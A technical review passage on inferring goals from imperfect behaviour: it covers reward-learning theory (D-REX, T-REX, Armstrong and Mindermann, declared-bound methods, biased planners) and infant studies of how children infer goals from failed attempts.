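The error is worse if the resident gives up on the market and goes to the nearby shop. With the bridge closed and no ferry, no run reaches the market at any noise level, so D-REX treats the market as irrelevant. It gives the shop a positive weight because noisy runs often miss it. Some of those runs may wander up to the closed bridge, which the clone avoids. The learned reward would then penalise approaching the bridge, so the resident's original attempt to cross would count as a mistake.

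Ranking behaviour by time can lead to the same conclusion. A resident who used to walk to the bridge and now goes straight to the shop has learned about the closure, and may want to reach the market as much as before. A learner that assumes later behaviour is better will treat the change as an improvement at reaching the shop. Ranking demonstrators by skill doesn't help either if the most skilled are those who know about the closure and no longer try to cross. The learner can separate the goal from the workaround only if it knows that the bridge was closed or sees what people do when it is open.

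## What imperfect behaviour can establish about a reward

Every method for learning from failures or rankings depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. Recording more behaviour can't replace this assumption, because the same behaviour always fits opposite accounts of what a person wants. Given such an assumption, theorems can establish how much ambiguity remains and when the learner will do better than its demonstrators.

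### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

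Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add nothing. Even then, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces $\pi$. Consider again the resident who walks to the closed bridge, turns back and buys at the shop. At least three explanations fit:

- The resident wants to reach the market but does not know that the bridge is closed.
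- The resident wants exactly this walk and this purchase, and plans perfectly.
- The resident wants to avoid all of it, and always picks the worst available action.

When several explanations fit equally well, a common rule, Occam's razor, is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. An explanation in which people want exactly what they do is barely longer than that minimum. Its reward is 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. An explanation with zero reward everywhere and a planner that ignores the reward is about as short.

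Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If planner $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$, then a planner that flips the sign of its input before applying $p$ turns $-R$ into $\pi$. The second explanation adds only two minus signs, so it is almost as short a program as the first. A learner that chose the wrong explanation would try to minimise the person's true reward.

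These results require a programming language in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum, are short. In a contrived language, the right explanation could be a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, mainly because it would need a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The result about opposite rewards does not depend on this conjecture.

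"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People who agree about what someone else was trying to do must already share some of these assumptions.

Labels and rankings have the same problem, because they are also human behaviour. Someone who ranks attempts in reverse order of preference produces the same list as someone with the opposite preferences who ranks honestly. T-REX has to assume that people rank honestly, but that is usually easier to defend than assuming that they perform a task nearly perfectly.

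### When a learned reward beats the demonstrator

In the paper that introduced D-REX, Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which a learner will outperform its demonstrators. The learned reward is linear in the features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The true reward differs from it in each state by some error. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy trained on the learned reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy under the true one. Then $\hat\pi$ earns a higher true return than the average demonstration if

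$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the true return of the best policy minus the average true return of the demonstrations. On the right, $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state. The occupancy error, $\epsilon_\Phi$, is the largest difference between how much of any single feature $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ accumulate.

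The right side is the furthest $\hat\pi$ can fall below the best policy, $\pi^*$. At each step, the learned reward may be too high by up to $\epsilon_{\max}$ where $\hat\pi$ goes and too low by up to $\epsilon_{\max}$ where $\pi^*$ goes. Together these errors reach at most $2\epsilon_{\max}$ per step, and the discounted sum over an infinite run multiplies this by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so no policy can earn more than 10. Suppose also that the best policy earns 9 and the occupancy error is 0.5.

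| Average demonstration | Shortfall | Largest reward error | Right side | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.5 | No |
| 8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | No |

In the first row, the learner earns at least 7.5. The last row shows that a better demonstrator is harder to beat with the same learned reward. In the other rows without a guarantee, the learner may still beat the demonstrator, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

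The same calculation shows that the occupancy error is harmless if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. In that case, $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much under the learned reward as $\pi^*$ does, so only errors in that reward can make it perform worse than $\pi^*$. The right side then falls to 1.0 in the first row.

The largest error is much harder to control because it covers every state, including those no demonstration reached. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm came from a reward that was accurate on familiar behaviour but badly wrong elsewhere. Such a reward can have a small average error and still fail the condition. Checking the condition also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to explain why extrapolation worked, but a learner can't use it to predict whether extrapolation will work.

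### Each comparison as a cut

A ranking reduces reward error by ruling out weights. If someone ranks run $j$ above run $i$, and the reward is linear, the weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot (\Phi_j - \Phi_i) > 0$$

where $\Phi_i$ and $\Phi_j$ are the total features of the two runs. This inequality makes a straight cut through the space of possible weights and keeps one side.

The delivery robot's three runs, from worst to best, had 1 parcel and 3 collisions, 2 parcels and 2 collisions, and 4 parcels and 1 collision. Only the direction of the weights matters for choosing a policy, and the possible directions span 360 degrees. Ranking the middle run above the worst requires the weight on parcels to exceed the weight on collisions, which leaves 180 degrees. Ranking the best above the middle leaves 162 degrees. Ranking the best above the worst rules out no more directions, because it follows from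 the other two rankings.

A comparison in which the lower-ranked run has more parcels is far more useful. If the person ranks a rushed run with 8 parcels and 5 collisions below the run with 4 parcels and 1 collision, only 72 degrees of possible reward directions remain. This excludes the reward that counts only parcels.

Brown and colleagues use these cuts to show that a full ranking of policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing the optimal policy does. Knowing the optimal policy gives one cut for each alternative, since the optimal policy must earn at least as much as each of them. A full ranking has the optimal policy at the top, so it gives the same cuts plus those between the other policies. The extra cuts can only shrink the remaining region or leave it unchanged.

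The extra constraints matter when circumstances change. Suppose a resident always crosses an open bridge to the market. A reward of 1 for the market and 0 for everything else explains this perfectly, but it doesn't show what the resident would want if the bridge closed. A ranking that included the alternatives would show this. However, the result applies to a ranking of every policy, so it doesn't show that ranking a few poor attempts is better than seeing one excellent one.

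### How quickly comparisons reduce ambiguity

Brown and colleagues also estimate how many comparisons a learner needs. To remove $x$% of the wrong rewards, they calculate that it takes

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

random comparisons. By this formula, one comparison removes half of the wrong rewards and seven remove more than 99%.

The proof assumes that every comparison is correct and drawn at random from all possible pairs of runs. It also assumes that wrong rewards are spread evenly, so that each comparison rules out about half of those left. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw comparisons this way in practice. In the delivery example, three comparisons left 45% of the circle, whereas halving each time would have left 12.5%.

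Even random comparisons can't keep halving the possibilities when there are few features. With two features, each comparison is a line through the centre of the circle, and seven lines create at most 14 sectors. The sector that contains the true weights must then cover at least a fourteenth of the circle on average, or about 7%, while the formula predicts 0.8%. Halving fails because weights close to the true ones imply the same preference in most comparisons, so few comparisons rule them out. With seven or more features, seven comparisons can create 128 regions, and repeated halving becomes possible. The formula is therefore more plausible when there are at least as many features as comparisons.

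Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited correct comparisons leave a smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited optimal demonstrations. A demonstration implies that the chosen run is at least as good as others from the same starting point. Comparisons can also rank two poor runs, or runs from different starting points. The proof that the set is strictly smaller assumes that at least one comparison adds something the demonstrations don't already imply.

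The order reverses when feedback is limited. When Larian and colleagues allowed five pieces of feedback in a small gridworld, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each demonstration implies many constraints on the reward and a comparison supplies only one.

Neither kind of feedback can reveal the weight of something that is the same in every possible run. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out rewards that fail in another, if the second environment allows differences between runs that the first does not. While the bridge is closed and there is no other way across, no run can reach the market, so comparing runs does not constrain the weight on reaching it.

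They propose collecting feedback in several well-chosen environments. In tests on 50 related gridworld layouts, the method used about four layouts on average for demonstrations and six for comparisons. The learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in layouts held back for testing. The program that chose the feedback had access to the true reward, so the tests show what is possible with ideal teaching, not with the feedback ordinary users would provide.

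### Combining demonstrators with known limits

A learner may know roughly how good each demonstrator is without having a ranking. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) start with one optimal expert and add several suboptimal ones whose degree of suboptimality the learner knows. The extra experts can considerably shrink the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the behaviour and the assumptions about it. However, estimating this set is statistically harder than with one expert.

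Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the optimal expert. They describe each demonstrator $k$ by an occupancy $d_k$, the share of discounted time the person spends on each combination of state and action. Rewards are at least zero and sum to 1 over all combinations, which fixes their scale. Under a reward $r$, the person's suboptimality is

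$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d_k) = \max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k$$

where the maximum covers only behaviour that is possible in the environment. Each demonstrator comes with a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on this number. A reward is compatible with that person if it keeps their suboptimality within the bound, and the feasible set contains the rewards compatible with everyone. Finding a reward in this set is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve.

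The declared bounds have to be true. If someone declares a bound of 0.05 for a person whose real suboptimality is 0.2, the method rules out the true reward. A very loose bound keeps the true reward but rules out few others.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} < \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of state-action combinations that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of time the new person spends on others. To see why, take a reward that gives $1/n$ to each visited combination and nothing to the rest. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under it, but the new one loses $\alpha/n$. If the new person's bound is smaller than that loss, this reward has to go. With 20 visited combinations and a newcomer who spends 30% of the time elsewhere, a bound below 0.015 is enough. The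 number is small because the rewards sum to 1, so each visited combination has a reward of only 0.05.

### When the true goal can be recovered

Shrinking the set of possible rewards is useful only if the remaining rewards lead to the right behaviour. Kim and colleagues measure this by how far the truly optimal policy falls short of optimal under whichever reward in the set makes that shortfall largest. If the shortfall is zero, the policy is optimal under every remaining reward.

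One of their theorems covers nearly optimal demonstrators. The worst suboptimality is at most a demonstrator's distance from optimal behaviour plus their declared bound. A demonstrator who takes wrong actions 5% of the time has a distance of 0.10, because the distance counts both the 5% missing from the right actions and the 5% added to the wrong ones. If the declared bound is 0.05, the worst suboptimality is at most 0.15.

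Another theorem requires no near-optimal demonstrator. A reward counts as bad if the optimal policy falls short by more than $\delta$ under it. The theorem applies if, for every bad reward, some demonstrator meets two conditions. The demonstrator must be within $\delta$ of their declared bound under some acceptable reward, and the optimal policy's lead over them must be larger under the bad reward than under the acceptable one. The demonstrator would then exceed their bound under the bad reward, which rules that reward out.

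This condition is harder to meet than it may appear. Suppose a reward is positive only for an action the optimal policy never takes, and zero otherwise. The optimal policy then gets zero reward and does no better than anyone else. The condition therefore fails unless $\delta$ is at least the largest share of time that any policy could spend on that action. In a single one-step choice, this share is 1, so the guarantee is empty. The theorem is informative only where no such action could take up much of a person's time.

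Covering all the right choices is not enough either. Suppose that on each trip, a courier meets one of two junctions with equal probability and picks one of two roads. One courier chooses correctly only at the first junction, and another only at the second. If each right road is worth 0.5 and each wrong road nothing, both couriers have a suboptimality of 0.25. If the rewards are swapped, each courier still gets one junction right and has the same suboptimality, so both rewards fit the declared bounds. Ranking both couriers above someone who takes the originally wrong road every time would rule out the swapped reward, and Kim and colleagues show how to add such comparisons to their method.

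The method also needs a way to choose among the remaining rewards, because a reward that is equal everywhere makes every demonstrator optimal and so always fits the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy that they assume is much worse.

### Counterexamples and tests

Kim and colleagues construct cases in which older methods choose a bad reward although the declared bounds nearly determine the right one. Their case for maximum entropy IRL is a choice between two actions, where one good demonstrator nearly always picks the right action and many bad demonstrators always pick the wrong one. The bad demonstrators have a declared bound of 1, which rules out no rewards, so the feasible set depends only on the good demonstrator. Maximum entropy IRL counts everyone's choices, so enough bad demonstrators outweigh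 the good one. Giving them a lower $\beta$ only raises the number required. With $\beta = 3$ for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the others, 59 bad demonstrators are enough to make the learned reward for the wrong action at least 0.9 higher than for the right one. The counterexample fails if $\beta$ is zero for demonstrators whose declared bound rules out no rewards.

The counterexample for ranking has three actions. A good demonstrator always takes action 1, two middling ones take action 2 about 95% of the time and action 1 otherwise, and a bad one always takes action 3. The learner receives three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the bad one. Minimising T-REX's loss then assigns the whole reward to action 2, because two of the three comparisons favour it.

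This example leaves out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the middling ones. If the learner gets those too, the same loss assigns the whole reward to action 1. Kim and colleagues' method also benefits from a declared bound of zero for the good demonstrator, which identifies that person as optimal. The example therefore shows a weakness of incomplete rankings, not of ranking in general.

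Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid for their main experiment, with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. Simulated demonstrators knew about some of the portals and otherwise took the best route on foot. The table shows how suboptimal the truly optimal policy is under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps. Lower values are better.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
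|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last pair of rows is the more striking, because no demonstrator in that test knew more than one portal in 20. But they were all heading for the same destination by sensible routes, so they had much more in common with the optimal policy, and with each other, than the two couriers did.

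A smaller test used a language model and arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the model trained on declared bounds preferred a perfect answer to one with a mistake 75% of the time. The maximum entropy version averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators, below the 50% expected from guessing.

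In practice, people may not know the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking the results, but they have no principled way to choose them.

### The amount of data an imperfect demonstrator requires

Kim and colleagues' recovery theorems treat each person's behaviour as known exactly. A real learner has to estimate it from examples, and needs more of them when the demonstrator is imperfect. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that knows a finite list of possible rewards but not which one applies, and that has to perform within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ if the demonstrator is optimal, but can grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the demonstrator may be arbitrarily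 poor.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of that accuracy, the learner has to work out which answer the demonstrator favours. This takes on the order of 10,000 examples, because the wrong answer could easily be the more common one in a small sample.

The learner needs far fewer examples if it may give two answers and receive credit for the better one. In this case, it can offer both and needs no examples. For problems in general, Chakraborty and Ma prove that allowing two or more answers brings the number of examples needed back to $1/\varepsilon$, however poor the demonstrator. The learner still doesn't find out which answer the person wanted, so this helps only if someone can choose between the answers afterwards.

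### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Their simulations showed that biased people can reveal more, if the learner knows the bias. An ideal planner values each state by the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

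Chan and colleagues created biased planners by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ makes a planner short-sighted. Raising the probability $P$ of good outcomes makes it optimistic, and replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality.

One study tested eight biases in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the bias and its strength, and applied Bayes' rule exactly. For seven of the eight biases, there was at least one strength at which 30 steps of behaviour identified the reward better than a rational person's behaviour did. Other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

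A bias helps reveal a reward when it makes people with different preferences behave differently. The film viewer who watches only thrillers shows which genre they like best but not by how much, while noisy choices show both. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while noisy behaviour reveals it completely.

They found the same pattern in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. A far-sighted driver merges between two cars however much they value speed. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed tries to overtake by going off the road. The table shows how well a learner that knew the driver's planning horizon could infer the reward. Log loss is lower when the learner gives the true reward a higher probability, and giving all four rewards equal probability scores 1.386. The other columns come from a second inference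 method, which estimates the weights directly.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of learned and true weights | Return from using the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

From the most far-sighted driver, the learner gained almost nothing over a guess.

A mistaken belief can be informative in the same way, as when the resident walked to the bridge without knowing it was closed.

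### The cost of a wrong model

Chan and colleagues next had the learner assume that every biased person was noisily rational, as the standard model does. This harmed the learner's inferences about the reward far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting beliefs.

In one gridworld example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. An observer using the noisy-rationality model, which has no such horizon, would assume the person considered both rewards and infer that the nearby one can't be much smaller than the distant one. An observer using a model with the right horizon would infer nothing about the distant reward.

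An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better in many cases than one that used the noisy-rationality model. A learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a gradual discount in place of a fixed horizon, also did better.

These people were all simulated and had one bias each, while real people have several at once. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also means that the learner can't discover the type of bias from behaviour alone. It needs other evidence, such as experiments on how people plan or knowledge of what a person believed when they acted.

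## What children infer from failed attempts

Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that nobody can work out a goal from behaviour without assuming something about how people err. Children seem to have useful assumptions of this kind before they can say much. At 18 months, they can watch an adult try and fail to do something with a toy, then complete the action themselves. Psychologists disagree about whether they understand what the adult wanted or only notice what the toy can do.

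### Meltzoff's experiments

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects made in his laboratory, so no child had played with them before. He divided the children into four groups of ten. The first group watched an adult complete an act with each object three times. The second watched the adult try and fail three times to complete the same act. For example, the adult's hand slipped off one end of a dumbbell, or a stick came down to the left of a button, then to the right, then above it. The third group watched the adult handle the objects for just as long without attempting the act, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

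The adult never named the act or showed disappointment in words or expression. The children therefore had to recognise from the movements alone that the adult had not finished. The table shows how many children in each group produced the act.

| Act | No demonstration | Handling only | Failed attempts | Completed acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the dumbbell apart | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Press a recessed button with a stick | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
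| Hang a loop on a prong | 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Lower a string of beads into a cylinder | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Fit a square with a hole over a post | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total out of 50 trials | 12 | 10 | 40 | 38 |

Children who saw only failures produced an average of 4.00 of the five acts, compared with 3.80 for those who saw the acts completed, 1.20 for those who saw no demonstration and 1.00 for those who only saw the objects being handled. They took about five seconds to produce an act, compared with four seconds for children who had seen it completed, and Meltzoff saw no trial and error. Most didn't need practice, since eight of the ten succeeded with the first object they received.

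Meltzoff thinks it unlikely that some children set out to copy the failed movement and completed the act by accident, partly because missing the post is easier than fitting a hole over it. When a child's hand slipped off the dumbbell, the child immediately pulled harder and stopped only when the dumbbell came apart.

A further experiment tested whether the movements alone suggest the act. Thirty children watched a woman try to pull the dumbbell apart and fail. Another thirty watched a box with two mechanical arms make the same movements, its pincers gripping the dumbbell, moving outwards and slipping off. Both groups watched closely without fussing. Afterwards, 60% of the children who had watched the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine.

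Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds interpret the behaviour of people, but not of things, in terms of goals. He leaves open whether the children thought of an intention in the adult's mind or only of a result that the act was aimed at. The second, weaker reading is enough for learning from failure, since a reward function also describes what someone is trying to achieve without describing their thoughts.

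### Whether the objects alone suggest the act

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, propose a simpler explanation. When an adult drops a string of beads on the rim of a cylinder, a child sees the two objects touch and may notice that one fits inside the other. In Meltzoff's handling group, the beads fell without touching the cylinder. The failed attempts therefore differed from the handling both in the adult's apparent aim and in bringing the relevant parts together, along much the same path as the completed act.

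To test this, Huang and colleagues ran two experiments with copies of Meltzoff's objects and ten children per group. The children were about 19 months old in one experiment and 17 months old in the other. Two new displays contained no failed attempt. In one, a screen hid the adult at work, so the child saw the objects only before and after the completed act. For the box, the child only heard the buzzer that the button sets off. In the other display, the adult held the relevant parts close together once, for ten seconds, and put them back. The dumbbell was already in one piece, so the adult held it still.

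The researchers also recorded the first thing each child did with each object. The table gives the share of trials in which children produced the target act.

| What the child saw | Age 19 months, within 20 seconds | Age 19 months, first action | Age 17 months, within 20 seconds | Age 17 months, first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
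| Before and after only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% | 28% |
| Handling only | 25% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

Within the 20 seconds, children who had seen no attempt did about as well as those who had seen three failures. Children who had seen failed attempts usually did something other than the target act first. Huang and colleagues argue that if they had understood the adult's aim, they would have gone straight to the target act, as most children did after seeing it completed. They add that children rarely copied the movements in the handling display, although the adult clearly meant to make those too. In Meltzoff's experiment, by contrast, nine of the ten children in the handling group copied at least one such movement.

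The results leave room for both explanations. Groups of ten are too small to show that two displays work equally well, and among the older children the before-and-after group did not differ significantly from the handling group either. The success rate after failed attempts was also well below Meltzoff's 80%, perhaps partly because the researchers counted near misses separately. And the before-and-after display shows the finished result, which a failed attempt never does, so children could arrive at the same act by copying the result after that display and by inferring the goal after a failed attempt.

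*Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects* (Huang and Charman, 2005) avoids that last problem by digitally erasing the adult from films of failed attempts. Infants of 17 months saw a stick rise by itself, move towards the box and come down beside the button. They produced the target act in 56% of trials, and as their first action in 32%. Rates were similar, at 60% and 36%, after a video in which the objects completed the act by themselves. In an earlier experiment in the same study, infants who saw only the objects in their starting positions managed 16% and 6%. Those who saw the adult's hands go through the motions, with the moving object erased, did not do significantly better, even though their video also showed the finished result.

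Meltzoff's machine experiment, which seems to contradict this, is weak evidence about the other four objects because the machine handled only the dumbbell, which was the exception in Huang and Charman's study. None of the ten infants who watched it move through a failed attempt pulled it apart as their first action, and only four did so within 20 seconds. A dumbbell that stays in one piece gives little sign that it comes apart, whereas beads that brush the rim of a cylinder show where they might go.

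However, an action may still appear to have a goal after the person is erased. A stick that rises by itself and moves toward a button three times may look as though it is trying to reach the button. Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn's *Inferring the goals of a non-human agent* (2001) reports that 15-month-olds completed the failed acts of a non-human demonstrator. Huang and Charman's videos show that infants don't need to see a human body, but they don't show that the infants ignored goals.

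Huang and Charman describe a 1998 experiment by Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello that gives stronger evidence that infants use more than the objects. An adult performed two actions in a row for 16-month-olds, saying "There!" after one and "Whoops!" after the other. The infants tended to copy the action the adult had marked as intended. Both actions led to the same result, so the result can't explain the preference. But the words worked much like the labels that robots receive, so the experiment doesn't show that infants can recognise a failure without such words.

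### Replications and the age limit

Several laboratories have replicated Meltzoff's basic finding. Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, confirmed it for 18-month-olds. According to Huang and colleagues, these children produced the intended act in 72% of trials after seeing failed attempts and 84% after seeing completed ones. But 12-month-olds seldom produced an act they had only seen an adult try and fail to do.

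This need not mean that they missed the goal. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, point out that the task requires a child to imagine a result that never happened and then bring it about. Nielsen (2009), in *12-Month-Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts*, made the result easier to imagine by using new objects whose possible uses were more obvious. With these objects, 12-month-olds produced the intended act as often after watching failed attempts as after watching successful ones.

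Tests that require no imitation also suggest that infants understand failed attempts at an earlier age. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a study in *Psychological Science*, used visual habituation, in which infants see an event until they lose interest and researchers then measure how long they look at a changed version. Both 10- and 12-month-olds recognised that a failed reach had a goal. The age limit in Bellagamba and Tomasello's study therefore seems to come at least partly from the difficulty of working out what unfamiliar objects can do. This supports Huang and colleagues' emphasis on the objects but does not show that only the objects matter.

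Studies that showed children failed attempts on video have had mixed results. Bellagamba, Pace and colleagues (2012), in *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation*, found that even 18- and 24-month-olds seldom completed an act after watching an adult fail at it on video. Children who shared attention with the experimenter more while watching did better. These findings are hard to reconcile with Huang and Charman's, in which 17-month-olds completed over half the acts after watching objects move by themselves. One possible reason for the difference is that Huang and Charman's experimenter pointed to the screen or called the infants' names when they looked away.

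### Unable or unwilling

Failing to do something looks different from choosing not to do it, even when the outcome is the same. In *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), an adult handed toys to infants but sometimes did not give them one. In some trials the adult was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or kept it to play with. In others the adult was unable, for example because the toy fell. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with the unwilling adult, reaching for the toy or looking away more. Infants aged 6 months reacted the same way to both.

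Schwier and colleagues cite this study as evidence that infants look beyond surface behaviour to a goal, which may differ from what happens. A learner that recorded only whether the toy arrived could not distinguish an adult who dropped it from one who kept it. In the noisy-rationality model, the adult who drops the toy may value giving it but have a low $\beta$, while the adult who keeps it may choose very reliably but have a different reward.

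The infants may have distinguished teasing from dropping without working out what the adult wanted. The two involve different movements, and an infant could find teasing annoying. The experiment shows that infants are sensitive to the difference from about nine months, but it is weaker evidence of how they represent that difference.

### Methods that people choose and methods forced on them

An obstacle can also force someone to reach a goal in an odd way. Schwier and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in which an adult bent over and switched on a light box with her forehead. When her hands had been free, 69% of 14-month-olds used their own heads a week later. When she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders, only 21% did, and most pressed the light with their hands.

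Schwier and colleagues gave 12-month-olds a different task with the same structure. An adult walked a toy dog up to the door of a cardboard house, moved its nose forward twice as if testing the door, backed it away and made it jump in through the chimney. Half of the 32 infants saw this with the door closed, and half with the door open. The adult then opened the door if it was closed, showed every infant that it was open and handed over the dog.

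Of the 16 infants who had seen an adult put the dog through the chimney when the door was open, 13 did the same at least once in two trials. Only 7 of the 16 who had seen the adult do this with the door closed did so. With the door open, the adult had chosen the chimney over an alternative. With it closed, the chimney was the only option, so using it revealed no preference, as with the resident's purchase at the shop.

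Nine of the 16 infants who had seen the closed door never copied the detour when the door was open. These infants could see the obstacle, unlike D-REX in the ferry example.

The evidence has weaknesses. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first trial, so the result depends mainly on what infants did after a second demonstration. Many infants also used the door, and those who used both routes in one trial always tried the door first. This suggests that even infants who copied the use of the chimney often saw the door as the normal way in.

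Distraction could produce the same pattern without any reasoning about choice. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) tested this explanation with the light box. It first replicated the original difference: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when the researchers familiarised infants with the unusual sight, 11 of 15 copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied. If infants had been reasoning that she had no choice, familiarity should have made no difference. Adding a distraction while her hands were free reduced the number to 8 of 15, but a drop that small could easily be chance.

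The chimney experiment is less open to this objection, because the dog moved the same way in both conditions and the adult drew attention to the door each time. Still, the open door could have attracted infants simply because they had just seen it closed. Together, the studies show that infants copy an odd method less when an obstacle accompanies it, but they don't settle whether infants understand that the obstacle left no alternative.

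### The cues that mark an attempt

Meltzoff says the demonstrator seemed to be trying because the attempts were repeated and effortful. The attempts with each object also failed in slightly different ways, usually at about the same distance from success. He argues that infants couldn't have worked out the intended act by continuing the pattern of movements, because after misses to the left, to the right and above the button, the natural continuation would be a miss below it.

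A calculation shows why the variation matters. Suppose that the stick lands 3 centimetres to the left of the button, then 3 centimetres to the right, then 3 centimetres above. Suppose also that people's misses scatter around their target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres in each direction. If $d_i$ is the distance from a possible target to the landing point of miss $i$, the probability of the misses is proportional to

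$$\exp\left(-\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots}{2 \times 3^2}\right)$$

An observer who sees only the first miss should favour the place where the stick landed over the button, by about 1.6 to 1. After the second miss, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of the button, and after the third they are 4.5 to 1. If all three misses had landed on the same spot to the left, the odds would be 4.5 to 1 in favour of that spot. Repeated misses therefore help an observer find the goal only if they vary around it.

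The misses average a centimetre above the button, so a target there would fit them slightly better. An observer still picks the button as the target because it can be pressed, while the surface above it is bare. The observer uses knowledge of objects to identify plausible goals, and the movements to help choose among them. On this view, Huang and colleagues' explanation and Meltzoff's describe two parts of the same inference.

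Effort matters most for the dumbbell, where there are no landing points to compare. The adult grips both ends and pulls outwards until a hand slips, which shows the direction of the intended change and suggests that something is resisting it.

Meltzoff did not remove these cues one at a time, so his experiments can't show how much each contributes. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, holding the parts close together, with no repetition, misses or visible effort, led to about as many target acts as the failed attempts. Children may not need any of these three cues when objects fit together in an obvious way.

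A learner who saw only the final states would have almost no evidence of what the adult was trying to do. The dumbbell was still in one piece, the button was unpressed, and the loop and beads lay on the table, whether the adult had tried and failed or had merely handled the objects. Yet children who had watched the movements produced 40 target acts after failed attempts and 10 after handling.

A photograph of the finished result would be more useful, although Bellagamba and Tomasello found that infants of both ages reproduced an act less often after seeing only its result than after seeing the whole action. A failed attempt never produces the intended result.

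## Inferring the goal of a blocked action

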